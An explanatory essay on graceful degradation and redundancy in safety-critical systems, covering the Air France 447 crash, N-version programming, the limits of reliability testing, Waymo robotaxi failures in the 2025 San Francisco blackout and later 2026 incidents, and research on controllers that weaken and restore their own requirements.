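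If the pilots are a backup for the speed sensors, an engineer can multiply their separate chances of failure to estimate the chance that both fail, but only if the failures are independent. On Flight 447, the ice that blocked the sensors also led to the pilots' confusion. Human backups can fail together in other ways, for example when many robotaxis need assistance from a few remote helpers at once. The handover to the pilots seems the best overall explanation of the accident, because it shows how weaknesses in training and design became dangerous together. The co-pilot's climb was still an error, and the earlier crews avoided it.

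### Warnings before the crash and changes after it

Airbus had classed a sudden loss of speed readings as "major", the second-lowest of four classes, on the assumption that airlines would train their pilots in the procedure for it. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents that ice or water in the probes could have caused, nine of them in 2008. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed, and kept the classification.

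The European Aviation Safety Agency and Airbus reviewed the problem, and in March 2009 the agency decided not to require new probes. Air France began replacing its probes with a newer model and modified the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off.

The BEA made 41 recommendations. It asked regulators to require regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. It called for studies of high-altitude clouds so that regulators could revise the tests for equipment such as Pitot probes. It asked for stricter criteria for choosing the pilot who stands in for a resting captain.

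A French lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved those mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of manslaughter and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000 each, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reported that the court called them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions.

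That goes further than the investigators did, who listed the pilots' actions among the causes and were not trying to assign blame. Both companies said they would appeal, according to LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*.

### Different programs that fail together

The probes failed together because they were exposed to the same ice. Software has a more basic version of this problem because three copies of a program contain the same bugs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts this with hardware, where parts tend to wear out independently, so a spare can make a system much more reliable.

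In 1978, engineers proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams independently write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that the majority of the programs produce. If the teams make different mistakes, that answer should nearly always be right.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. The versions were very reliable individually. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), reported that two or more of them failed on the same input substantially more often than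 independence would predict. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level in 1986, at least for the problem the programmers worked on.

A likely reason is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Separate teams also share any errors in the specification.

The result annoyed some supporters of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused their critics of misdescribing the work and pointed out that their experiment had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. N-version programming could still be useful despite their result, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose three programs each fail once in 10,000 runs. If they fail independently, at least two of them fail together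 about three times in 100 million runs. If each program instead fails on 1% of the inputs that make any given other program fail, at least two fail together about three times in a million runs. The vote then fails about 100 times as often as an engineer who assumed independence would calculate, but still only about one-thirtieth as often as a single program.

Cost was long the other main objection, since three programs cost roughly three times as much as one. Language models have made code much cheaper, and people have begun to experiment with many versions again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Cheaper code does not by itself stop the versions from failing together.

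### Failure rates too low to measure

Measuring the failure rate of the whole system would avoid the assumption that failures are independent. But Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that this is impossible in practice when the rate has to be very low. The same difficulty made 300 hours of testing weak evidence of Remote Agent's reliability.

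If the target is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would need about three billion flights in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program meets it. That is 30 billion hours, or roughly 3.4 million years. Testing a thousand copies at once would reduce the time to 3,400 years, and a single failure would mean fixing the program and starting again. Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models, which predict a program's future reliability from its record as its makers find and fix bugs, would also require too much testing.

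N-version programming would shorten testing only if the programs failed independently. Two programs that each fail once in about 32,000 flights would then fail together once in a billion flights, and testers could check each program's own rate in about six weeks with a thousand copies. But Knight and Leveson had found the independence assumption to be false in their experiment, and Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can justify it for systems that have to be this reliable. To confirm that the pair almost never fails together, testers would have to run the pair for as long as they would have run a single program.

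Later writers on software safety have largely accepted this limit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

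### What planned fallbacks still achieve

Defenders of conventional engineering can point out that airliners rarely crash. In most recent years, fewer than one airline flight in a million has ended in a fatal accident, even though engines, sensors and computers fail much more often than that. Redundancy handles most single faults so well that passengers never learn of them. On the 13 earlier flights, even losing several speed readings at once caused nothing worse than a few unsettled minutes.

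The industry also corrects its calculations after aircraft enter service. After pilots reported faulty speed readings on A330s in the years up to 2001, the French authorities made airlines replace an earlier type of probe. Manufacturers and regulators can correct a wrong assumption if they recognise it in minor incidents before it causes an accident. This works best for aircraft that fly in large numbers for decades, with recorders on board and investigators to read them, whereas a new kind of autonomous machine has no such history.

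This record counts against Nivel and colleagues' view that ordinary engineering cannot deal with the loss of resources at all. Engineers who plan every fallback in advance have built machines that lose parts and keep working, millions of times a year. Flight 447 shows a narrower weakness in this approach. The aircraft's designers had ranked the losses sensibly and the computers made the planned changes, but the last step relied on the pilots doing something that the designers had assumed they could do and had never properly tested.

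European law now encourages AI developers to plan in a similar way. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". The article was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The article doesn't specify how a developer should show that a backup will still work after the event that disabled the main system.

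## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout and later emergencies

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many of its traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had programmed its cars to cross junctions with dark lights and employed remote staff they could consult. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions, buses and an ambulance. This was a common-cause failure like the one on Flight 447, because the same blackout made the cars need human help and overloaded the staff who provided it.

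### Where a robotaxi may drive and how it stops

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. It might include city streets in light rain but exclude snow. Waymo's cars are at level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, so inside their domain they drive without anyone on board ready to take over. If a car leaves its domain or develops a fault, it has to reach what SAE's standard J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

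Under J3016, a car can meet this definition by pulling over or by stopping in its lane. Stopping in a lane may be harmless on an empty street at night, but it can hold up a fire engine at a busy junction, and the definition is about crashes rather than obstruction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says he has pushed for four years to add a "floor" to the concept, below which a stop would not count. He also says that a car that waits for remote help in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

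Older safety standards for car electronics deal mainly with parts that malfunction. A robotaxi can also be dangerous when every part works as intended, for example if its software mistakes a gap between two traffic cones for an open lane. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers such hazards. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must make the known hazardous situations acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is small enough.

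UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for the developer to provide a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard lists many hazards and common oversights that the argument must address, but it sets no passing score for driving. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting, became one of the most quoted critics of Waymo after the blackout.

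### The afternoon of 20 December

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, and the car waited for an answer. Waymo had added this check as a precaution when its service was new, and it had worked in smaller outages.

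The outage began at 1:09 pm, according to PG&E, the local electricity company. Smart Cities Dive reported that it peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that license robotaxis, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to depots.

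Waymo's managers told a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 why the company had not stopped earlier, The Voice of San Francisco reported. They said that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic and that Waymo's protocol was to take passengers to their destinations rather than cancel trips in progress.

The city's records describe an earlier start to the trouble. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed on behalf of the emergency services too, lists three occasions when a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department:

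- At 2:20 pm the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a robotaxi blocking traffic, and had to move it so that other crews could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled robotaxi on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A robotaxi blocked a street near a fire to which the department had sent crews at 5:32 pm. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

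The first of these happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot explain all of the day's problems.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That day, the city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls, compared with an average of 2,785. Eventually the mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road.

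The transport agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport, making one transit vehicle 41 minutes late. The agency believes the true number was much higher, because its staff were too busy running the service to write reports.

### Counting stops and cars

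Waymo at first refused to say how often its cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The regulator counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help.

Some accounts mistakenly counted each of these stops as a separate car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) referred to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, used a similar figure in its summary of the March hearing. These cannot be correct counts of cars, because Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and only 829 of them drove in the affected area during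 those hours. The stops averaged nearly two per car.

After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, about 63 cars, although some were already parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two that first responders had moved, but the city had records of at least four.

The total is a rough measure of the harm because it includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as those in ordinary congestion, and counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one. City planners would learn more from the duration and location of each stop, which Waymo has not given them.

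### How a small staff falls behind

When the blackout began, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith considered this and the possibility that the cars were rejecting the advice they received. He also suggested that robotaxi companies might have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive. Waymo's later account best fits an overload of requests.

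A simple example with invented numbers shows how overload develops. Suppose a company has 5,000 cars in a city, and each needs help once every 100 minutes on average. The staff receive 50 requests a minute and can clear 60, so they cope. If requests arrive at random, a standard result from the mathematics of queues puts an upper limit on the average wait:

average wait ≤ 1 / (requests cleared per minute − requests arriving per minute).

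This is six seconds at 50 requests a minute and one minute at 59, although the number of requests has risen by less than a fifth.

Now suppose a blackout makes each car ask for help about once every 55 minutes. The staff receive 90 requests a minute and still clear 60, so the queue grows by 30 a minute, or 1,800 an hour. (It would actually grow somewhat more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests.) A car that joins the queue after an hour waits half an hour for an answer. If requests then fall back to 50 a minute, the queue shrinks by only ten a minute and takes three hours to clear, so one hour of excess requests causes about four hours of delays. A similar lag may partly explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

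Real queues of cars can be worse than this, because stationary cars hold up others. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in pictures from the blackout were blocking one another. If the car at the front of a jam is 900th in the queue for help, answering the cars behind it first won't get them moving. Staff need to know which car to release first, and they can't learn that from a system that treats each car as a separate customer.

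Waymo told the March hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars across the country. Even with all of them on duty, that is one for every 43 or so cars. This ratio can be adequate as long as cars need help at different times. Waymo did not add assistants quickly enough on 20 December, although its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that the company analyses demand in detail and can increase the supply of assistants to match.

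### Saturation in Woods's theory

The backlog is an example of what Woods calls saturation, since the requests had used up the staff's capacity to respond. In his theory of graceful extensibility, Woods recommends keeping some capacity in reserve and acting before it runs out.

Woods describes three ways this goes wrong, and the blackout had elements of each. One is decompensation, which happens when problems multiply faster than a system can respond. Waymo's staff fell behind at about 5 pm, and the company took nearly another hour to suspend the service.

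Groups can also make things worse overall when each acts sensibly for its own goals. A car that waits for confirmation lowers its own risk of a crash, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can stop traffic across a district. Waymo wanted to complete its passengers' trips, which conflicted with the city's need for clear streets.

The third kind of breakdown is getting stuck in outdated approaches. Waymo has said that it introduced its confirmation check during its early deployment and was only now adapting it to its current scale. Waymo had also had warning that its hotline could fail. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

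The theory fits the case well, but that is fairly weak evidence for it, because almost any overload can be described as saturation afterwards and the theory doesn't predict how many requests Waymo could have handled. Simple queueing arithmetic would have given Waymo a more precise warning. Woods's ideas are more useful for explaining why a competent company might not do that arithmetic. Months of normal service would have given Waymo's managers little reason to think its limits were close.

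The blackout was also not much of a "model surprise" in Woods's sense, since Waymo had planned for dark signals and seen smaller outages. In its filing, Waymo called the combination of circumstances "a novel challenge", but Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the national road safety regulator, told Axios that this was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". They seem to be right. Waymo knew that a car might need help at a dark signal and that a blackout would darken many signals together, but it apparently did not work out what would happen to its staff if signals went dark across a third of a city and many cars needed help at once.

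### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to the cars. Jain explained that in a regional outage the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

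This is a better remedy than hiring more assistants. On 20 December, many cars were sending the same question, and information about the power supply would have answered much of it. The remedy removes a human check that Waymo once thought worth having, but that check probably prevented few mistakes at most of the junctions and had become very disruptive during the blackout.

Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a triage system for urgent problems. It would not say how many people it had hired to handle surges or when its extra capacity would be ready.

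Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make companies keep a backup for them. She and Koopman also want operators to meet extra conditions before their fleets can grow beyond a certain size, according to the Cyprus Mail. Such conditions would address the cause directly, because Waymo's precaution had worked with fewer cars and smaller outages. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disasters and invite city officials. Woods reports that the operators of some large digital services already do something similar, using small failures to learn how to handle bigger ones.

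None of these remedies requires the kind of machine that Nivel and colleagues had in mind. Engineers found the weakness and changed the rule, but only after the cars had failed in public, and no car could have changed the rule for itself that afternoon. A human driver stopped in front of an ambulance would usually see that getting out of the way mattered more than being certain about the traffic light. Waymo's designers had decided in advance that a car should wait for confirmation, and the car could not compare the small benefit of confirmation with the harm caused by the delay.

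### Gridlock and floods in 2026

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge caused gridlock, and dozens of Waymo cars stalled in it. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away. Battery charge is easy to monitor and the date of the fireworks was known in advance, but a car has to act on a low battery while it can still move, because it cannot reach a charger once traffic stops. A low battery that would be routine on a normal evening then leaves the car blocking the road.

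Floods have been more difficult because the software has to judge whether a car can safely drive through the water. In May 2026 a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. The company paused its service in five southern cities that month and tightened its restrictions on driving in bad weather.

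On 18 November a storm brought central San Francisco 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand because of the forecast. At least five still got stuck in flooded streets, and the company suspended the service shortly after 11 am. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) described how one passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction. Waymo's staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely into the right-hand lane.

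The reported problem in May was that cars drove into water, while in November they mostly stopped in it or in front of it. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) suggests that Waymo has chosen to make its cars stop when in doubt, even if they block traffic. If so, the company has replaced a more dangerous error with a less dangerous one, which is better for passengers but does not solve the problem for everyone else.

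Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storm, at 4 am on Monday 23 November, after several days of talks with the mayor's office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is what Woods recommends, acting while there is still room to manoeuvre. For the fleet as a whole, it was also a kind of graceful degradation, because Waymo gave up carrying passengers to keep the streets clear for emergency crews. People made the decision using a forecast. That decision is much harder to make in an earthquake, which comes without warning when the cars are already on the road.

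### Driving into closed lanes

Waymo's most serious problem of 2026 came in April and May, when its robotaxis drove past signs for closed ramps and into work zones on motorways in Arizona and California instead of stopping. The company paused its motorway service, recalled about 3,900 cars in June and gradually resumed the service from late July with new software.

Eleven more cars entered closed motorway lanes after 1 October. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three robotaxis drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the other state agency that licenses robotaxis, barred Waymo's driverless cars from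 the state's motorways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then suspended motorway trips in all its markets and later that month recalled about 4,500 cars.

Waymo had already narrowed the cars' operational design domain so that they would meet fewer closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) noted that three of the 11 incidents took place on 9 November, three days after that change. Limiting the domain can keep a car off a road that its operator knows is closed, but at an unexpected closure the car's software must still recognise the cones and signs. Waymo had introduced the limit because the software failed to do that.

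This is a clear example of the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, because nobody has reported a broken part. Koopman attributes it to Waymo's move to an "end-to-end" system, which learns to drive from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. He thinks such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting, such as a gap between two cones. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, which reported his view, adds that speed makes matters worse. In a city, a car can often escape a confusing situation by braking. At 100 km/h it needs much more room to stop, and it may be past the danger before a remote assistant replies.

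In the blackout, cars requested help that most of them probably did not need, while in the work zones they apparently drove on when they should have stopped or requested help. A degraded mode is useful only if the system can tell when to enter it, and a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no reason to slow down. The lecture slides *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025) describe this as the danger of literal-minded machines, which do the right thing for the world in their model when the actual world is different.

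### The crash record

Waymo's defenders can point to its very good record in ordinary driving. The company told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco have had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. Across all its driverless miles, it puts the reduction at 95% for serious crashes and 82% for crashes that injure someone. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars injured nobody.

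A reduction of that size matters more to public safety than a few hours of blocked junctions. But the figures don't measure graceful degradation. Waymo's published comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, so it doesn't cover motorways. It also leaves out harm that involves no collision, such as a late ambulance. Averages over many millions of miles include very few disasters, so a fleet could have an excellent average and still fail badly in an earthquake. The stops may even have contributed to the good record, since a stationary car is less likely to hit anyone hard.

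### New rules for emergencies

California had addressed some of these problems before the blackout in a 2024 law, AB 1777. From 1 July 2026, it requires operators to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted this requirement with the 53-minute call. But Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, told the supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle, so firefighters have to do it.

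In April 2026 the DMV announced rules that put the law into effect and add to it. Emergency officials can now declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, and send its boundary to the companies electronically. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that a company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break the rule. The rules also set new standards for remote staff and require companies to report more data, according to Sierra Daily News.

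These rules give people outside the company some control over what a fleet gives up, but they still depend on cars that can move and staff who are free to direct them. San Francisco asked for a more demanding rule that would make companies expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and test those plans in exercises with the city. In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin, backed by San Francisco's mayor and fire chief, announced a federal bill that would require robotaxi companies to communicate better with first responders, The Voice of San Francisco reported in *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026).

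### Stopping a robotaxi on purpose

People can also trigger a degraded mode deliberately. In the summer of 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel discovered that putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet would immobilise it. The car switched on its hazard lights and stayed put until someone removed the cone. The group used the trick on cars from Waymo and from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, and spread it through online videos. It was protesting against the companies' expansion plans, which state regulators were about to vote on.

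The city partly shared the activists' grievance. By early August 2023, the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). In some cases, cars had stopped in the way of crews heading to an emergency. The protesters were causing more stops of a similar kind to draw attention to the problem.

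Stopping is a reasonable response to an unexplained object on the bonnet, which might be blocking a sensor or have come from a collision. But an opponent can put objects there deliberately, as often as they like, and can choose the place and time that will do most harm. Engineers who estimate how often a car will need to stop usually treat such events as accidents that happen at some average rate. A cone costs a few dollars and takes seconds to place, while the company may have to send someone across the city to remove it.

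Enough people with cones could also overwhelm a company's staff, much as the blackout did, even if they left most of the fleet alone. Waymo could make its cars harder to stop, but then they would be more likely to keep going when something was really wrong. California's no-entry zones create a similar problem. Officials can clear a street of robotaxis with an electronic message, so they need a channel that nobody else can imitate.

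## An underwater vehicle that weakens and restores its own requirements

Waymo's cars waited for confirmation at dark traffic lights because their designers had given them no way to relax that precaution when it became too disruptive. Some software engineers want to give machines a controlled way to relax their requirements. A machine would meet its original requirement for as long as it could, switch to an easier version when it had to, and return to the original when conditions improved.

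*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) describes a program that weakens and restores a system's requirements, and a trial of it on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows and inspects a seabed pipeline. Engineers usually write one routine for degrading, another for recovering, and rules for switching between them. Chu and Garlan treat degrading as weakening a requirement and recovering as strengthening it again, so a single search program can do both. Engineers can change a requirement without rewriting the routines.

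### A requirement with a number and a time limit

The vehicle needs to see the pipeline, so it has to move closer if the water turns murky. The requirement is that whenever visibility is below 20 metres, the vehicle must get within 10 metres of the pipeline in the next 5 seconds.

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about measurements that change over time. In this language, the core of the requirement is

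visibility < 20 → ◇[0,5] (distance to pipeline < 10).

The arrow means "if … then", the diamond means "at some moment", and the brackets give the time window in seconds from now. A square means "at every moment". The vehicle's other requirement, □[0,1] (thrust > 100), is that its thrusters produce more than 100 newtons of thrust throughout the next second.

Signal temporal logic gives each formula a robustness value in addition to the usual true or false. This value measures the margin by which the requirement holds or fails. For a single measurement, it is the gap between the measurement and the threshold, and it is negative if the vehicle has broken the requirement. If the requirement must hold at every moment in a period, its robustness is the worst margin in that period, because one lapse breaks it. If it needs to hold only once, its robustness is the best margin.

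Suppose the thrust is 110 newtons now and 80 newtons a second later. The margins are +10 and −20, so the robustness is −20. Lowering the threshold to 70 newtons would raise the margins to +40 and +10, and the robustness to +10. Chu and Garlan measure the degree of weakening by this rise in robustness, here 30 newtons.

### Finding the smallest weakening

Engineers first define an optimal version of each requirement, which is the strictest one worth having, and a minimum version, which is the weakest one they will accept. For the underwater vehicle, the time limit for getting close to the pipeline can increase from 5 seconds to 15, and the required thrust can fall from 100 newtons to 50.

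When a detector finds a problem, such as a failed thruster, the program uses a model of the vehicle and its surroundings to predict the results of different actions. It then searches jointly for a sequence of actions and a version of the requirement that the vehicle can meet. The new version must stay within the engineers' limits and weaken the current one as little as possible. The search uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution when the constraints are linear and some of the choices are whole numbers, such as how many thrusters to run. The program repeats its predictions as new measurements arrive.

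For example, suppose the vehicle is 20 metres from the pipeline when visibility drops, and can safely approach at no more than 1 metre a second. After 5 seconds it would still be 15 metres away, so the robustness of the original requirement is 10 − 15 = −5 metres. With a 15-second limit, it could get within 5 metres, and the robustness would be +5 metres. But it would come within 10 metres just after the tenth second, so the program would choose a limit slightly above 10 seconds rather than 15.

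If the water clears a little, the program runs the same search in reverse to find the strictest version of the requirement that the vehicle can now meet. At 1.5 metres a second, the vehicle could cover the 10 metres in just under 7 seconds, so the program would tighten the limit to about 7 seconds. It would restore the 5-second limit once the vehicle could safely approach at more than 2 metres a second.

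### The trial

Chu and Garlan generated 100 random missions in a simulator, varying the visibility, the number of working thrusters, the timing of the failures and the positions of the vehicle and the pipeline. They compared their program with TOMASys, an existing framework that responds to each problem with an action engineers chose beforehand. For example, if the vehicle loses sight of the pipeline, TOMASys makes it dive several metres.

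With the new program, the vehicle inspected 86 metres of pipeline on average, compared with 50 metres under TOMASys. The distance also varied more from mission to mission, with a standard deviation of 37 metres against 23. The new program did better on robustness too, roughly doubling the total for the visibility requirement. Pipeline length is the more convincing measure because the program's search is based on robustness.

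A difference this large over 100 missions is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new program could plan its actions afresh and change its requirements, while TOMASys could do neither. Chu and Garlan credit both abilities, but they did not test a version that could plan but had to keep its original requirements, so the trial doesn't show how much the vehicle gained from weakening them.

The program may also perform worse at sea than it did in the simulator. Chu and Garlan read the simulator's source code to make sure that their model largely matched it, but a real sea has currents that the model leaves out. The search added an average of 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, and the vehicle had only half a second per cycle. That was fast enough for two short requirements, but a longer list or a slower computer could use up the remaining time.

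### Three sets of assumptions about a corridor

The underwater vehicle changes a number in a requirement but otherwise keeps its goal. Sometimes a machine needs a different goal. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) proposes that engineers write several tiers of assumptions about the world, ranked from optimistic to pessimistic, and give each tier its own goal.

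In one example, a robot starts at its base and has to reach the far end of a corridor. It can walk one step at a time or run the whole way at once. The engineers don't know exactly what the corridor is like or how reliable the robot's legs are.

| Tier | Assumptions | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Walking and running always work | Reach the far end undamaged |
| Middle | Walking and running always move the robot forward but may scratch it | Reach the far end, scratched or not |
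| Bottom | Walking may scratch the robot without moving it, and running may break it | Be at the base for servicing, in working order |

The robot begins with the top tier's assumptions and goal. If it moves forward but gets scratched, it drops to the middle tier, because the top tier's assumptions rule out scratches. If it tries to walk but doesn't move, it drops to the bottom tier and heads back to base. It always drops to the highest tier whose assumptions are consistent with what happened, so it lowers its goal no more than necessary.

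The robot must not take any action that would make unreachable a lower-tier goal that it might later need. Under the top tier's assumptions, running is safe and quick. But if those assumptions are wrong, running could break the robot, and then it could not reach any of the three goals. So the robot always walks, which keeps its fallbacks available but makes the trip slower when running would have been fine. The Waymo cars that ran out of battery in the Fourth of July gridlock had lost their fallbacks in this way, since they could no longer even pull over.

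A planning program works out the robot's actions for all three tiers before the robot sets off. This lets engineers prove that the robot can reach each tier's goal from any state in which it might enter that tier, provided that the tier's assumptions hold. But the planning is slow, and even this tiny example took about 600 seconds on an ordinary computer. The robot also cannot return to a higher tier, so a brief fault can leave it with a modest goal for the rest of its mission.

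### Learning weaker rules from a surprise

In both of these systems, engineers describe the weaker requirements in advance. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) presents a program that works out weaker rules after something unexpected happens.

GR(1), short for Generalised Reactivity of rank 1, is a class of specifications made up of assumptions about the environment's behaviour and guarantees about the system's behaviour. Existing software can turn such a specification into a controller that provably keeps its guarantees as long as the assumptions hold. Once an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies and the controller may do anything.

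One example is a pump in a coal mine. It must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The two rules are compatible only under the specification's assumption that high water and methane never occur together, and they conflict when the sensors report both.

The crudest repair is to delete the broken assumption and whichever guarantee now causes a conflict. The controller then runs the pump all the time if engineers delete the methane rule, or never if they delete the water rule. A more careful repair is to run the pump when the water is high unless there is methane, which changes the pump's behaviour only in the case nobody had planned for.

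Georgescu and colleagues' program searches for finer repairs of this sort, such as adding a condition to a rule, allowing an alternative outcome, or replacing "always" with "eventually". It first weakens the broken assumptions just enough to be consistent with the sensor readings. A checker then tests whether any controller could satisfy the new specification. If none could, the checker produces an example of how the environment could force the system to violate the specification, and the program uses that example to decide which guarantees to weaken.

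They tested it on five small systems from earlier research: the mine pump, a lift, two sets of traffic lights, and an arbiter that shares a data connection between two devices. By their criteria, the learned repair was better than deletion in all five. The arbiter's specification, for example, assumed that nobody would ever switch it off. After the arbiter went off, the program learned to assume instead that the arbiter would always come back on eventually and would be off only when neither device was requesting access. With those assumptions, the arbiter could keep all its guarantees, whereas deletion would have removed the rule against granting access while switched off.

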